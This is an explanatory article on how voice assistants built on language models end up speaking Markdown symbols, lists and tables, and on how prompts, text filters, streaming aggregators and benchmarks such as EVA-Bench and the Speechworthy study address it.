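# Markdown, lists and headings in voice assistant and text-to-speech output

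## How a written answer is turned into speech

Many current voice assistants use a large language model to compose their spoken answers, often the same model that powers a text chat product. Those models learned to write for a screen, where headings, bullet points, bold type and tables help a reader find things. When a speech engine reads such an answer aloud, the listener may hear the names of punctuation marks, or a run of facts with nothing to show where one ends and the next begins. To address this, developers have tried giving the model instructions, filtering its text, training it further, using a second model to reword the answer, and adding a screen.

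Suppose someone asks how to get to the airport, and a chat model returns this:

```
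## Getting to the airport

- **Train**: 35 minutes, no changes
- Bus: 50 minutes
- Taxi: 25 minutes without traffic

The train costs $12.50.

| Option | Price  |
|--------|--------|
| Train  | $12.50 |
| Taxi   | $48    |
```

Markdown is a set of plain-text marks, such as number signs, asterisks and pipes, that software turns into headings, bold type, lists and tables. According to Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), John Gruber published it in 2004, in collaboration with Aaron Swartz, for people writing web pages. A chat window hides the marks and shows the formatting. Text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into speech, can't display formatting. Unless something cleans the text first, it receives the marks along with the words, and engines differ a good deal in how they handle them.

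Text-to-speech engines treat Markdown asterisks differently. According to Deepgram's *Prompting Voice Agents*, a guide for developers who build phone agents, double asterisks around "important" come out as "star star important star star". On the engine described in Inworld's *Prompting for TTS*, single asterisks make the voice stress a word, and only double asterisks, the usual Markdown for bold, are read aloud. The engine described in SESTEK's *TTS Best Practices* may pronounce an asterisk or ignore it. The same answer can therefore sound clean on one engine and absurd on another, and users of the home-automation system Home Assistant complain about roughly this in the forum thread *Removing formatting in an LLM response*.

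It is just as uncertain how an engine will read the other marks. SESTEK lists "hash", "hashtag" and "number" as possible readings of a number sign, so the title could begin "hash hash". In Deepgram's example, the hyphen in front of a bullet is read as "dash", while SESTEK's engine often links hyphenated words with little or no pause. There is no full stop after "airport" or after any of the bullets, so unless the engine pauses at line breaks, it will read the title, the train option and the bus option without a pause between them.

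The table probably comes out worst. SESTEK's engine pauses for 400 milliseconds at a full stop and 150 at a comma, but only 1 at a vertical bar. At those settings, the bottom two rows would sound something like "train twelve dollars and fifty cents taxi forty-eight dollars". The listener would have heard the headings "option price" earlier, with nothing to connect them to these values.

Text normalization rewrites numbers, symbols and abbreviations as the words a person would say, so "$12.50" becomes "twelve dollars and fifty cents". Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, describe how long this task remained difficult for purely neural systems. The systems made what they call unrecoverable errors, which are fluent but wrong readings, such as reading a number ending in 567 as "five hundred seventy six". A listener who would notice a stray "star star" at once can't tell from the sound alone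 that a price is wrong.

Li and Sproat now regard number reading as practically solved for the largest language models. They invented six number-naming systems, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few dozen worked examples from each, and tested it on 500 unseen numbers. The only discrepancies, in two of the systems, came from bugs in the researchers' own setup. Dedicated speech engines do worse. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) compares six of them on 1,375 Chinese and English cases containing numbers, prices, codes, formulas and symbols. The best engine, the paper's own, got 65.7 percent of the English cases right, with 82.8 percent for money expressions but only 45.1 percent for formulas, units and symbols. The weakest got 7.4 percent of the English cases right. The cases are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show error rates for everyday speech, but they are a reason to check how a given engine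 reads "$12.50".

A developer can leave normalization to the speech software or have the language model write the words out itself. Inworld lets developers turn normalization on or off, recommends leaving it on in most cases, and notes that it slightly delays each request. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) prefer to train the language model to write speakable text, because a separate rewriting step can't start until it has complete sentences and has to suit each speech engine's input format.

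The easiest way to get speakable text from a model is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's maker gives the model before the user speaks. Deepgram's product has a single text field for it, and the sample prompt there bans headings, bold, bullets and brackets. Inworld's sample tells the model to use single asterisks and bracketed sounds such as "[sigh]", which Deepgram's engine would presumably read aloud as "bracket sigh bracket", so a prompt has to suit the speech engine. The model may also not follow the prompt. Deepgram advises developers to treat the prompt as policy and enforce it in their own server code where reliability matters.

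### Three designs, and where the text gets in

In a cascaded system, speech recognition transcribes the question, a text language model answers the transcript, and TTS speaks the answer. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which lists the drawbacks as slow, stilted responses and information lost between the models. *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that most deployed assistants still use this design. Unless the prompt mentions a listener, nothing distinguishes the transcript from a typed request, so the airport answer reaches the speech engine with all its formatting marks. Between the language model and TTS, a developer can add a filter or a verbalizer, which is a separate model that rewrites the answer as text fit to be spoken.

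A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio itself. The turn-based kind, of which OpenAI gives ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode as an example, waits for the user to stop speaking before it replies. No separate engine reads out a finished text, but written style can still get in through the training data, because developers make some of that data by running text conversations through a speech synthesizer. *Audio Interaction Model* (2026) includes a prompt for cleaning this text before the synthesizer CosyVoice voices it. A rewriting model strips out Markdown, web addresses and emojis, and replaces any code block longer than three lines with the words "code omitted". A team that skipped such a step would be training its model on speech in which the formatting is read aloud.

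Some speech models also generate text as they talk. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a stream of text guides the audio, which is generated in parallel or a moment later. Its main example is Moshi, whose text track supplies the words that its audio tracks speak. If the text is written like a chat model's answer, the speech will sound like one too, though perhaps because of long, document-like sentences rather than spoken asterisks.

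Full duplex means being able to listen and speak at the same time. Lu and colleagues found more than a dozen systems that claim it but work in quite different ways. Some have a controller outside the language model that yields when the user interrupts. Others handle both speakers' audio as parallel streams inside one model. *DuplexCascade* keeps the three-part cascade and gets full-duplex behavior by cutting long turns into very short ones. Where Markdown might enter depends on which component produces the words, and the label alone is little help in identifying it. Markdown can also enter through delegation, in which a voice model hands a hard request to a stronger text model and then speaks the result. OpenAI's full-duplex GPT‑Live uses delegation.

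### Why chat models write for the eye

Language models are trained on Markdown long before anyone tunes them as assistants. Freeburg notes that widely used training datasets draw on GitHub and Stack Exchange, which are full of Markdown, but concedes that no precise figure for its share is public. There is a little direct evidence that models start producing Markdown because of this early training. Ten samples from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been tuned on instructions or ratings, contained 28 Markdown features.

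Developers then use preference training to adjust the model toward answers that raters, or a model trained on their choices, prefer. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) points out that the raters read the answers and that the example instructions were also text. Some rating guidelines explicitly favor formatting. Those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preference data, ask raters to generally prefer answers made more readable by paragraphs, lists and tables in Markdown, which is sound advice for a chat window.

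Ordinary users also seem to prefer formatted answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,113 votes from a French government site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 percent higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which models were competing and for other formatting. For headers, the figure was 9.1 percent, and for lists, 6.6 percent. After further adjustment for length and vocabulary, the figure for bold fell to 11 percent, and the figure for lists fell to 1.7 percent and was no longer statistically significant. These associations don't prove that bold text wins votes, since heavily formatted answers also tend to be longer and may be more complete. But they do suggest that developers who train a model on such votes risk teaching it to format,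 even unintentionally.

Markdown is fairly easy to switch off, at least in a simple setting. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and told them to use flowing prose without Markdown. Eleven complied completely, and the twelfth produced 0.9 Markdown features per 1,000 words. Essays are an easy test, however, because models are more likely to use a table or numbered list when asked for a price comparison or a set of steps. Removing Markdown also doesn't make a long answer shorter to listen to.

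### Listening is not reading

Readers set their own pace and can skip a paragraph, glance back at a figure, or look over a table before deciding which row matters. Speech comes in a fixed order, and listeners can't glance back at what they've heard. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) cites earlier findings that people tend to recall less after listening than after reading, and that for some listeners a second hearing helps less than rereading. People also use voice assistants on the move or while doing something else, which probably makes spoken answers harder to take in.

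In *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander*, Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek (2013) compared mind wandering and memory during reading and listening. They recruited 235 students in two samples and analyzed data from 211. Each student read one excerpt from a popular science book silently, read another aloud, and listened to a third while looking at a blank screen. Each excerpt was about 1,800 words long and was followed by a ten-item true-or-false test. Pop-up questions asked at intervals whether the student's mind had been wandering. Students reported mind wandering in response to 50.6 percent of these questions while listening and 35.6 percent while reading silently. Memory scores were lower after listening in both samples, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference of 1 to 11 percentage points in one and 3 to 11 in the other.

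The loss of memory was modest. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of listening, because the silent readers could set their own pace and the listeners could not. It is still realistic for voice assistants, whose users cannot set the pace either. But because the material was far longer than most spoken replies, the study is better evidence against reading long documents aloud than against speaking a three-sentence answer.

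Very short lists may be no harder to remember when heard than when read. In *Writing, Reading, and Listening Differentially Overload Working Memory Performance*, people recalled an average of 3.76 words from six-word lists that they heard and 3.51 from lists that they read. Research on telephone menus has produced mixed results. In *Investigating memory constraints on recall of options*, Le Bigot, Caroux and colleagues (2013) had 27 participants recall messages offering three, five or seven options. According to *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of speech interfaces, recall was significantly worse when a message offered five or more. The same review describes an experiment on booking health appointments in which offering fewer options at a time did not improve recall of the appointment.

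Designers often turn such findings into a rule of five items at most, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of memory. *A Comparison Of Broad Versus Deep Auditory Menu Structures* argues in its abstract that Miller's paper does not support the rule, and that splitting a menu into more levels to shorten each one demands more of working memory. Menus are also an imperfect model for answers, because a caller can forget the options they don't need, whereas someone listening to a recipe needs every step. The evidence gives decent support for keeping spoken lists short, but little for any particular number of items.

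People naturally list things aloud all the time. They say there are three ways to get to the airport, then introduce them with "first", "second" and "the last one". Deepgram's sample prompt for a medical scheduling agent bans lists, bullets and numbered items, but it also tells the agent to offer a short list of two or three appointment times, with "Tuesday at 10 AM or Thursday at 2 PM" as the model phrasing. The ban makes sense only if it covers written formatting and still allows spoken lists. A prompt that fails to separate the two could push a model into vague, run-together sentences where a plain "first" would have helped the caller more.

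Screen readers, which speak the contents of a display, mainly for blind users, show that structure can work in audio. A properly built web page turns the number signs of a Markdown heading into a heading element, so a screen reader can announce the heading and its level. It can also announce how many items a list has, and let the user jump between headings or move through a table cell by cell. For this reason, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines of the World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web, require that structure visible on the screen also be readable by software or described in text. A blind user reading the airport answer in a chat window would be worse off if the model had written it as one unbroken paragraph. A voice assistant's listener typically hears the same answer as a single stream, with no headings to jump between, so formatting that helps the blind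 user is useless or worse here.

### Three faults

The airport answer can go wrong for a listener in three ways, and fixing one problem may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

*Symbols read aloud* is the fault that people notice and joke about, such as "star star train star star". It is also the easiest to measure, because a program can count non-vocalizable characters, such as asterisks, brackets and pipes, which have no natural spoken form. Thonet and colleagues use a broader score that also penalizes abbreviations, web addresses and badly written prices. To check the score, they have one program speak the text and another transcribe the recording, then count the differences between the transcript and the original.

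*Structure lost* is the problem that remains if a filter only deletes the marks. No formatting characters are spoken, but the listener hears "option price train twelve dollars and fifty cents taxi forty-eight dollars". The repair is to put the relationships into words, such as "the train costs twelve dollars fifty, and a taxi costs forty-eight". Even a good rewording loses something when the original is a large table. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, describe a meeting participant who asks for the key decisions. The best answer may be a table, but a voice can offer only a spoken list, which is hard to go back over and revise.

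A reply can still have *too much content* after both of those repairs. Fluent sentences covering three routes, three journey times and two prices may be more than someone with a suitcase wanted. The rewriting prompt in *Audio Interaction Model*, for example, calls for removing every visual mark, but also for keeping roughly the original length and not summarizing. Deepgram and Inworld both recommend one or two sentences per reply as a default. That might give "Take the train. It's thirty-five minutes and costs twelve fifty." This is a good answer for most people, but it leaves out the taxi, which would have suited a traveler who was running late. Unlike deleting an asterisk, shortening an answer involves guessing what the person needed to know.

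## Home Assistant and phone agents: formatting symbols read aloud

The forum thread *HA Voice PE* describes a Home Assistant user who connected a Google text model to Piper, a speech engine that runs on local hardware. The user liked the setup until the model started putting Markdown in its answers. The model kept doing this even though the user had told it not to use Markdown or asterisks. Piper read a stressed word as "asterisk emphasis asterisk", and it read emoji as something like "winking face", surrounded by sounds the user couldn't make out.

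Another forum member put much of the blame on Piper. It uses a program called espeak-ng, which, the member said, tries to voice every character because nobody has adapted its dictionaries for conversation. If that's right, both the model, which wrote the asterisk, and the engine, which pronounced it, contributed to the problem. Members suggested replacing the characters inside Piper or using a small program to clean the text before it reached Piper. The user wanted something more flexible that would turn emphasis into a pause or a louder word instead of deleting it.

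The user eventually mostly solved the problem with a more unusual prompt. In it, the user told the model that it was serving a voice pipeline that malfunctions when asterisks appear, and that it should write only ASCII letters and digits. Taken literally, this rule forbids full stops, which a speech engine needs for its pauses. It also forbids the accented letters used in French and German, but the user asked for some of both languages in the same prompt, so the model presumably didn't take the rule literally.

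Developers have had similar trouble with Vapi, a platform for building phone agents. In the support thread *Assistant is saying "asterisk"*, an agent spelling out an email address said "asterisk" between the letters. The address came from a bullet point in the agent's knowledge base, the documents where it looks up facts. The developer's other agents used the same layout without problems. The developer first told the model never to say "asterisk" and to return plain text, then tried a longer instruction that listed the forbidden symbols and explained that the reply would be spoken. Neither worked. A second developer described the same fault with models from OpenAI and Google.

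In *Get artefacts in voice with gpt4o*, DomnulZeu reported that an agent read the start of a bold, numbered heading as "hashtag hashtag hashtag asterisk asterisk 1". Vapi's automated support assistant suggested code that removed the symbols from the developer's system prompt but not from the model's replies. Another developer in the thread pasted a search pattern for the symbols into the prompt, which didn't help either. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4 Turbo and limiting replies to 250 tokens seemed to work for a while, but the asterisks came back, and the agent was now slower and more expensive.

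Vapi's staff eventually added a filter and the asterisks stopped, but the developer found that product names in bold had disappeared too, so a sentence recommending a product began "1. is good for". Staff suspected the developer's connection to another service, but the thread ends without a confirmed cause. A filter that deletes everything between a pair of asterisks would produce this fault.

These reports show that users do hear formatting symbols read aloud, and that a clear instruction sometimes fails to prevent it. They can't show how often this happens, because people with working agents have little reason to open a support thread and nobody in these threads counted the calls that went well. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

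### Rules in the prompt

Developers usually try changing the prompt first, since it takes a minute. LiveKit's *Prompting guide*, for users of its voice-agent software, includes output rules that developers can copy. Deepgram has a longer sample prompt, and AWS's *Voice conversation prompts* covers Amazon's speech-to-speech model Nova 2 Sonic. OpenAI and Google also publish advice for their own voice models.

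| | LiveKit | Deepgram | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Plain text; no Markdown, lists, tables, code or emoji | Plain text; no Markdown, lists, brackets or stage directions | No rule in the baseline prompt |
| Length of a turn | One to three sentences, with one question at a time | One or two sentences, typically under 120 characters and at most 300 | Answer in one or two sentences, with three to five short ones in total |
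| Numbers | Spell out numbers and phone numbers | Say dates as "March fifteenth"; group the digits of phone numbers | No rule in the baseline prompt |
| Web addresses | Leave out "https://" | No rule in the sample scheduling prompt | No rule in the baseline prompt |

The gaps in the AWS column make some sense. LiveKit advises that formatting rules may be unnecessary for a model that produces speech directly, but that every voice agent needs an instruction to be concise. Amazon's baseline prompt fits this advice, since it calls for short answers that don't sound like a lecture or essay and doesn't mention Markdown. However, in another prompt, for questions where the model should explain its reasoning, Amazon tells it to avoid formatted lists and numbering. A model is most likely to number things in step-by-step explanations, so Amazon apparently doesn't think the problem has gone away completely.

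A response that used all five sentences Amazon allows would break both of the other length limits. Deepgram's character limit is the strictest because it also rules out responses that stay within the sentence limit but use two very long sentences. That limit suits booking an appointment better than explaining a tax rule. For thorough answers, Amazon has a separate prompt without the five-sentence cap.

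Telling a model to replace bold or italics with spoken phrases can make it overuse those phrases. AWS gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to use phrases such as "The key thing to remember is", which Nova 2 Sonic then uses very frequently. AWS recommends showing the model one or two sample answers in the desired tone, which is probably good advice for other models too.

It's less clear whether the prompt itself should contain Markdown. LiveKit recommends writing prompts in Markdown because it's easy for people and machines to read, and Deepgram's sample prompt uses headings and bullets even though it bans them in the agent's output. A reply in *GPT-4o Markdown Output Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, advises the opposite. It suggests that the model imitates the prompt's formatting, and offers a version of the prompt rewritten as ordinary paragraphs. Neither side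 has a controlled comparison. A developer whose agent keeps producing bullets could reasonably try the rewrite, since it takes little effort.

That thread also reports that the model's first reply was mostly free of Markdown but the second and later ones were full of it, a fault that a single test question would miss. Another member had found that GPT-4o stopped following such instructions as the conversation grew. This may partly explain why developers report more trouble than Freeburg's essay test would suggest. A phone agent has to avoid Markdown over many turns, often while reading from formatted documents. LiveKit's rule for that situation is that when a tool returns structured data, the agent should summarize it and not recite the identifiers.

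Deepgram suggests moving a rule from the prompt into server code when developers find themselves writing "ABSOLUTELY NEVER" and still see violations. The Vapi developer's first attempt, which used the words "Strictly NEVER", arguably already met that criterion.

#### When the same agent also answers typed questions

Some agents accept both speech and typing, and banning formatting would make their text replies harder to read. LiveKit's *Modality-aware instructions* describes how to give one agent two system prompts. Before each call to the language model, the software checks whether the user spoke or typed and supplies the matching prompt. If the developer hasn't written a prompt for typing, the agent uses the one for speech, so its reply may lack useful formatting.

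LiveKit's examples are mostly about understanding the user. Its scheduling agent should work out what a speaker means by "next Tuesday" and confirm the date aloud, but take a typed date literally and skip the confirmation. The same mechanism would let an agent answer the airport question with a table for someone typing and two sentences for someone talking.

The choice depends on whether the question was typed or spoken. Someone who types a question and has the reply read aloud would get the typed version unless the developer overrides it. A table in an earlier typed answer could also encourage more formatting on the next spoken turn, because it stays in the conversation history.

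### What a text filter does to an answer

A filter is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Vapi's *Voice formatting plan* documents one in unusual detail. It has 14 steps and runs by default. Here is a shortened version of the airport answer to put through it:

```
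## Getting to the airport
- **Train**: 35 minutes
- Taxi: 25 minutes

| Option | Price |
|---|---|
| Train | $12.50 |
| Taxi | $48 |
```

Steps 1 to 3 leave this answer unchanged. Step 1 removes anything inside angle brackets, except a few codes such as the one for a pause. Step 2 removes underscores, backticks and tildes but keeps asterisks. Step 3 would delete any phrase between asterisks, including the word "Train" here, but Vapi has it switched off.

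*Step 4* turns line breaks into full stops, so that the engine pauses between items. The answer is now one continuous line, wrapped here to fit the page:

```
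## Getting to the airport . - **Train**: 35 minutes .
- Taxi: 25 minutes . . | Option | Price | . |---|---| .
| Train | $12.50 | . | Taxi | $48 |
```

*Step 5* turns colons into full stops:

```
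## Getting to the airport . - **Train**. 35 minutes .
- Taxi. 25 minutes . . | Option | Price | . |---|---| .
| Train | $12.50 | . | Taxi | $48 |
```

*Steps 6 and 7* deal with acronyms, of which there are none, and dollar amounts:

```
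## Getting to the airport . - **Train**. 35 minutes .
- Taxi. 25 minutes . . | Option | Price | . |---|---| .
| Train | twelve dollars and fifty cents | .
| Taxi | forty eight dollars |
```

*Steps 8 to 12* rewrite email addresses, dates, times, units, percentages, phone numbers and finally any other numbers. Only the journey times should change:

```
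## Getting to the airport . - **Train**. thirty five minutes .
- Taxi. twenty five minutes . . | Option | Price | . |---|---| .
| Train | twelve dollars and fifty cents | .
| Taxi | forty eight dollars |
```

*Step 13* removes every asterisk, and *step 14* applies any replacements the developer has added. With no replacements, the speech engine receives this:

```
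## Getting to the airport . - Train. thirty five minutes .
- Taxi. twenty five minutes . . | Option | Price | . |---|---| .
| Train | twelve dollars and fifty cents | .
| Taxi | forty eight dollars |
```

The prices are now easy to speak and the bold marks are gone. The number signs, hyphens and vertical bars remain because none of the documented steps mentions them. Step 2 might remove more than the three symbols Vapi lists as examples, but if it doesn't, an engine that pronounces number signs would still start with "hash hash".

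The documented filter also makes the email complaint somewhat puzzling, because no asterisk should reach the speech engine when step 13 is running. Perhaps the filter was off, Vapi added that step later, or the model wrote out the word "asterisk", which the filter treated as an ordinary word.

#### Symbols that mean something

A developer could use step 14 to delete the remaining symbols, but deleting every hyphen would turn "10-15 minutes" into "1015 minutes" if the earlier steps had left the range as digits. A safer rule would delete only hyphens that follow a full stop, because by step 14 the text has no line breaks left to show which hyphens began a line.

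Vapi's built-in steps carry some of the same risk. If step 2 removes every underscore, as its description implies, then "john_doe@example.com" loses its underscore before step 8 prepares the address for speech. The caller hears a clear but wrong address, which may belong to someone else or not exist. Removing every asterisk likewise turns "3 * 7" into "3 7". A test file for LiveKit's filter includes that multiplication, the comparison "10 > 5", and a stray pair of tildes with a note that the filter should leave the tildes unchanged.

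Pipecat, an open-source framework for voice agents, is more selective. Its code for stripping Markdown looks for patterns, such as a word between two pairs of asterisks, or number signs at the start of a line followed by a space. It would remove the airport heading's number signs and leave "room #4" intact. But it has no rule for hyphen bullets or the vertical bars of a table, so it would leave both in. It can also alter arithmetic. In "2 * 3 * 4", it treats the two asterisks as italics markers around the 3 and deletes them.

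Numbers also require judgment. By default, Vapi reads 1200 as "twelve hundred" but anything above 2100 digit by digit, so 12345 becomes "1 2 3 4 5". This suits an account number but not a town's population. Pipecat's *VoiceFormatter* leaves bare numbers as digits unless the developer asks for words, on the grounds that room numbers, years and software versions are often clearer that way. Pipecat also spaces out "API" as "A P I", whereas Vapi's rule doesn't space out unknown capitalized words that contain vowels.

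#### What's left after the symbols have gone

Suppose the developer gets all the replacements right. The airport answer then becomes:

```
Getting to the airport . Train. thirty five minutes .
Taxi. twenty five minutes . . Option Price . .
Train twelve dollars and fifty cents . Taxi forty eight dollars
```

This text has no symbols for an engine to read aloud, but nobody would talk this way. "Train. Thirty five minutes." is a pair of fragments, and the full stop that replaced the colon weakens the connection between them. The listener hears "Getting to the airport" as another fragment, with no sign that it introduces everything after it. A nested list would be even harder to follow, because the indentation that showed which items belonged together would be gone.

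With one column of prices, the listener can still work out what the table meant because each price includes the word "dollars". If the table also had columns for the first and last departures, the listener would hear two departure times after each option and have to remember which column came first. Code could repeat the column name before every cell, but neither Vapi nor Pipecat documents a rule for this, and it would make a large table very tedious to listen to. Pipecat's *MarkdownTextFilter*, an older tool that the framework is phasing out, has an option to remove tables altogether, but this would also remove the prices, which appear nowhere else in this answer.

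The filter also hasn't made the answer shorter. It has lengthened the prices, since "$12.50" is now five words. Rebuilding the sentences and choosing what to leave out are tasks for a language model.

### Text that arrives in pieces

The steps above require the whole answer, but a voice agent usually starts speaking while the language model is still producing text, to avoid a silence on the line. A filter might therefore receive "\*\*impor" and, a moment later, "tant\*\*". Neither piece contains both the opening and closing asterisks, so a rule that looks for both would leave all four in place.

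Pipecat deals with this with aggregators, which hold back incoming text until there's enough to process. The default aggregator waits for the end of a sentence. Another waits for either the end of a sentence or a complete pair of markers. Pipecat's older filters processed each piece of text as it arrived, usually without holding anything back, although the Markdown filter kept track of whether it was inside a table or code block.

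Waiting for a complete sentence prevents most split words, but Markdown often isn't written in sentences. The airport answer has no full stop apart from the decimal point in $12.50. Unless the aggregator also treats line breaks as endings, the caller would hear nothing until the model had finished the table. Numbered headings can be cut too early, because the full stop after the number looks like the end of a sentence. In DomnulZeu's report, the logged text stops right after the "1." of a bold heading, before the closing asterisks. If the platform had cut the text there, a rule that only matches asterisks in pairs would have missed the opening ones.

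Removing single characters, as Vapi's step 13 does, avoids this difficulty because a filter can recognize an asterisk wherever the text is cut. However, it also damages multiplication signs, as described earlier. Matching pairs does less damage to the text, but the filter has to wait for the closing symbol. A filter that inserted column names into a table would have to store the header row long after the engine had spoken it. For tables and code, Pipecat currently advises having an aggregator mark off the whole block and then telling the speech engine to skip it.

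Developers also have to choose which copy of the text to clean. Pipecat's newer tools, called transforms, change only the text sent to the speech engine and leave the model's original wording in the conversation history. This is useful if the user can also see the answer on a screen. But on the next turn the model receives its earlier reply with the asterisks still in it, and the experience of the GPT-4o developers suggests that formatting can build up over a conversation. Pipecat also lets developers clean the text earlier, so that the history gets the cleaned version too. That seems the better default for an agent that only speaks, though nobody in these sources has measured the difference.

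### EVA-Bench and the length of spoken turns

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) provides a count over many calls, which the support threads can't. The ServiceNow team tested 12 voice agents on 213 customer-service scenarios, such as rebooking a flight or getting help from an IT desk. A second AI system played the caller over live audio. Each agent ran through every scenario five times, for 1,065 conversations per agent. Seven agents were cascades, three were speech-to-speech models, and two were hybrids, in which a language model processes the audio directly but a separate engine produces the speech.

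One of the scores is for conciseness. After each conversation, GPT-5.2 reads the transcript and rates every turn the agent took:

- A turn gets 3 if a listener could comfortably take it in at one hearing.
- It gets 2 for one minor fault that leaves it easy enough to follow.
- It gets 1 if it has a significant fault that would make it hard to follow.

The benchmark converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and averages them over the conversation. When GPT-5.2 marks a turn down, it must also name the fault, which can be padding, too many facts at once, reading out a long list instead of summarizing it, or more background than the situation calls for. The rating instructions describe two to four sentences as typical, which is looser than Deepgram's rule. They also make exceptions for turns that have to be long, such as spelling out a booking code or recapping the arrangements at the end of a call.

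The average score across the 12 agents was 0.78. The lowest was 0.685, for a cascade built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and the highest was about 0.84. Under 1 percent of conversations scored below the pass mark of 0.5, so by the benchmark's standard the agents were rarely too wordy.

But that pass mark is very lenient, as Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge, and the average score is less flattering. An average of 0.78 would mean that about 44 percent of turns had a fault if every fault was minor, or 22 percent if every fault was significant. The true share must be between the two, so at least roughly one turn in five contained something that GPT-5.2 marked as a fault. The researchers didn't tune the system prompts, and a developer who did could probably improve on these results.

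There was no clear gap in conciseness between the speech-to-speech models and the others. They differed more in the timing of replies, where the three speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 to 0.83 and the cascades 0.28 to 0.58. Producing audio directly evidently helped an agent reply at the right moment but didn't reliably make the reply shorter, so LiveKit's advice to ask every kind of agent for brevity looks sound.

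Two linguists independently rated 63 samples, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.823 against 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the linguists could see ratings and explanations from three candidate models, including GPT-5.2, while they worked, which may have made their answers more similar. None of the ratings came from callers who had to remember what the agent had just told them.

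The conciseness score doesn't account for formatting, since none of the four faults covers Markdown and the rating instructions don't mention it. A cascade could therefore put asterisks around every flight number and still get full marks for conciseness, as long as it kept its turns short. EVA-Bench has a separate yes-or-no measure, Speakability, which checks whether the agent's text is suitable for speech before the engine reads it. It is one of the benchmark's diagnostic measures, meant to help developers find the cause of a problem. According to *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026), which announced an earlier version with 20 systems and 50 airline scenarios, the team doesn't use those measures directly to rank agents.

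## The Speechworthy study: answers judged by ear

A 2024 study by Cho and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Amazon is an early controlled test of how a chat model should word an answer that someone will hear. They played answers to people and asked for their opinions, whereas the conciseness scores in EVA-Bench come from a language model that reads transcripts. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The methods remain more useful, and a Japanese team has since reused the data and several of the measures.

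### The same answers, read and heard

The researchers started with Dolly-15K, an open collection of requests and answers written by people. They removed requests that few people would make aloud, such as writing a film scene or summarizing a pasted article, and kept ones like "How do I start running?" They picked 80 of these at random, had GPT-4 answer them, and turned the answers into audio with Amazon Polly, a commercial speech engine. Three people rated each answer. Each rater did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order, and could not see the text while listening.

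The raters scored six qualities from 0 to 2:

| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The scale penalizes too little and too much equally for both length and amount of information, but excess accounted for 90 percent of the lower scores for length and 87.5 percent of those for information.

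The words were the same in both tasks, so the drop must have something to do with hearing them. The drop in the length score is equivalent to about one rating in four falling by a single step, from "adequate" to "long". The other two drops are smaller. They are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but the researchers made six comparisons, which makes it easier to get one or two weak results by chance. The length finding is therefore the most reliable of the three. Listeners found the answers just as relevant and correct as readers did, but wanted them shorter.

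The survey is much less useful on formatting. None of its six questions mentions symbols, although GPT-4 used many of them at the time. The researchers counted an average of 35 non-vocalizable characters per answer from a slightly later version. If Polly read any symbols aloud, the recording became longer and harder to follow, and the rater had no way to record the cause. A list with silent bullets could have had a similar effect.

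The researchers didn't test long and short versions of each answer, each with and without formatting, so they couldn't separate the effect of symbols from the effect of length. The survey supports the claim that GPT-4's answers were too long for listening, but it doesn't show how much removing the asterisks would help if the length stayed the same.

### Radio rules in a system prompt

People who write for radio have worked on this problem for decades, and Cho and colleagues took their rules mainly from two books, Jonathan Kern's 2008 guide for the American network NPR and Jessica Abel's 2015 book on radio storytelling. The rules include:

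- Use simple words, give each idea its own sentence, and put the subject near the start.
- Keep to normal word order. Newspapers often put "today" before the verb, but nobody says "I today went shopping".
- Avoid hyphenated adjectives such as "mineral-rich".
- Don't use too many names and numbers.
- Avoid tongue twisters and heavy alliteration.

Unlike a radio audience, someone using a voice assistant can ask it to repeat or explain. The survey gave some reason to think the general advice still applies, since listeners wanted shorter and easier answers. It didn't test any rule separately, so it doesn't show whether hyphenated adjectives bother people talking to an assistant.

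The researchers turned the rules and the survey results into a system prompt, which they adjusted by trying it on 20 sample requests:

| Instruction to the model | Origin |
|---|---|
| Answer colloquially, in simple words and sentences | Radio |
| Avoid jargon, hyphenated adjectives, tongue twisters and too much alliteration | Radio |
| Be compact, but keep the key information | Survey |
| If the answer has several steps, give only the first three to five, then ask whether the user wants to continue | Survey |
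| Leave out parentheses, numbered or bulleted lists, and anything else that can't be spoken | Trial and error |
| Make the answer easy for a speech engine to say and a listener to understand | A general aim, for cases the other rules miss |

The prompt doesn't include the radio rule about names and numbers, which is a little surprising because that rule would have helped with the airport answer more than a ban on alliteration.

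The instruction about steps is the most interesting one. A summary of a ten-step repair leaves out details that the user may never learn, whereas an assistant that gives the first four steps and waits for a reply can still give the other six. Pausing also lets the user work at their own pace, as a reader already can. But the assistant then has to keep track of where it stopped, and someone who wants an overview before starting has to ask for one. The survey supports shorter turns in general, but it doesn't specifically support a limit of three, four or five steps.

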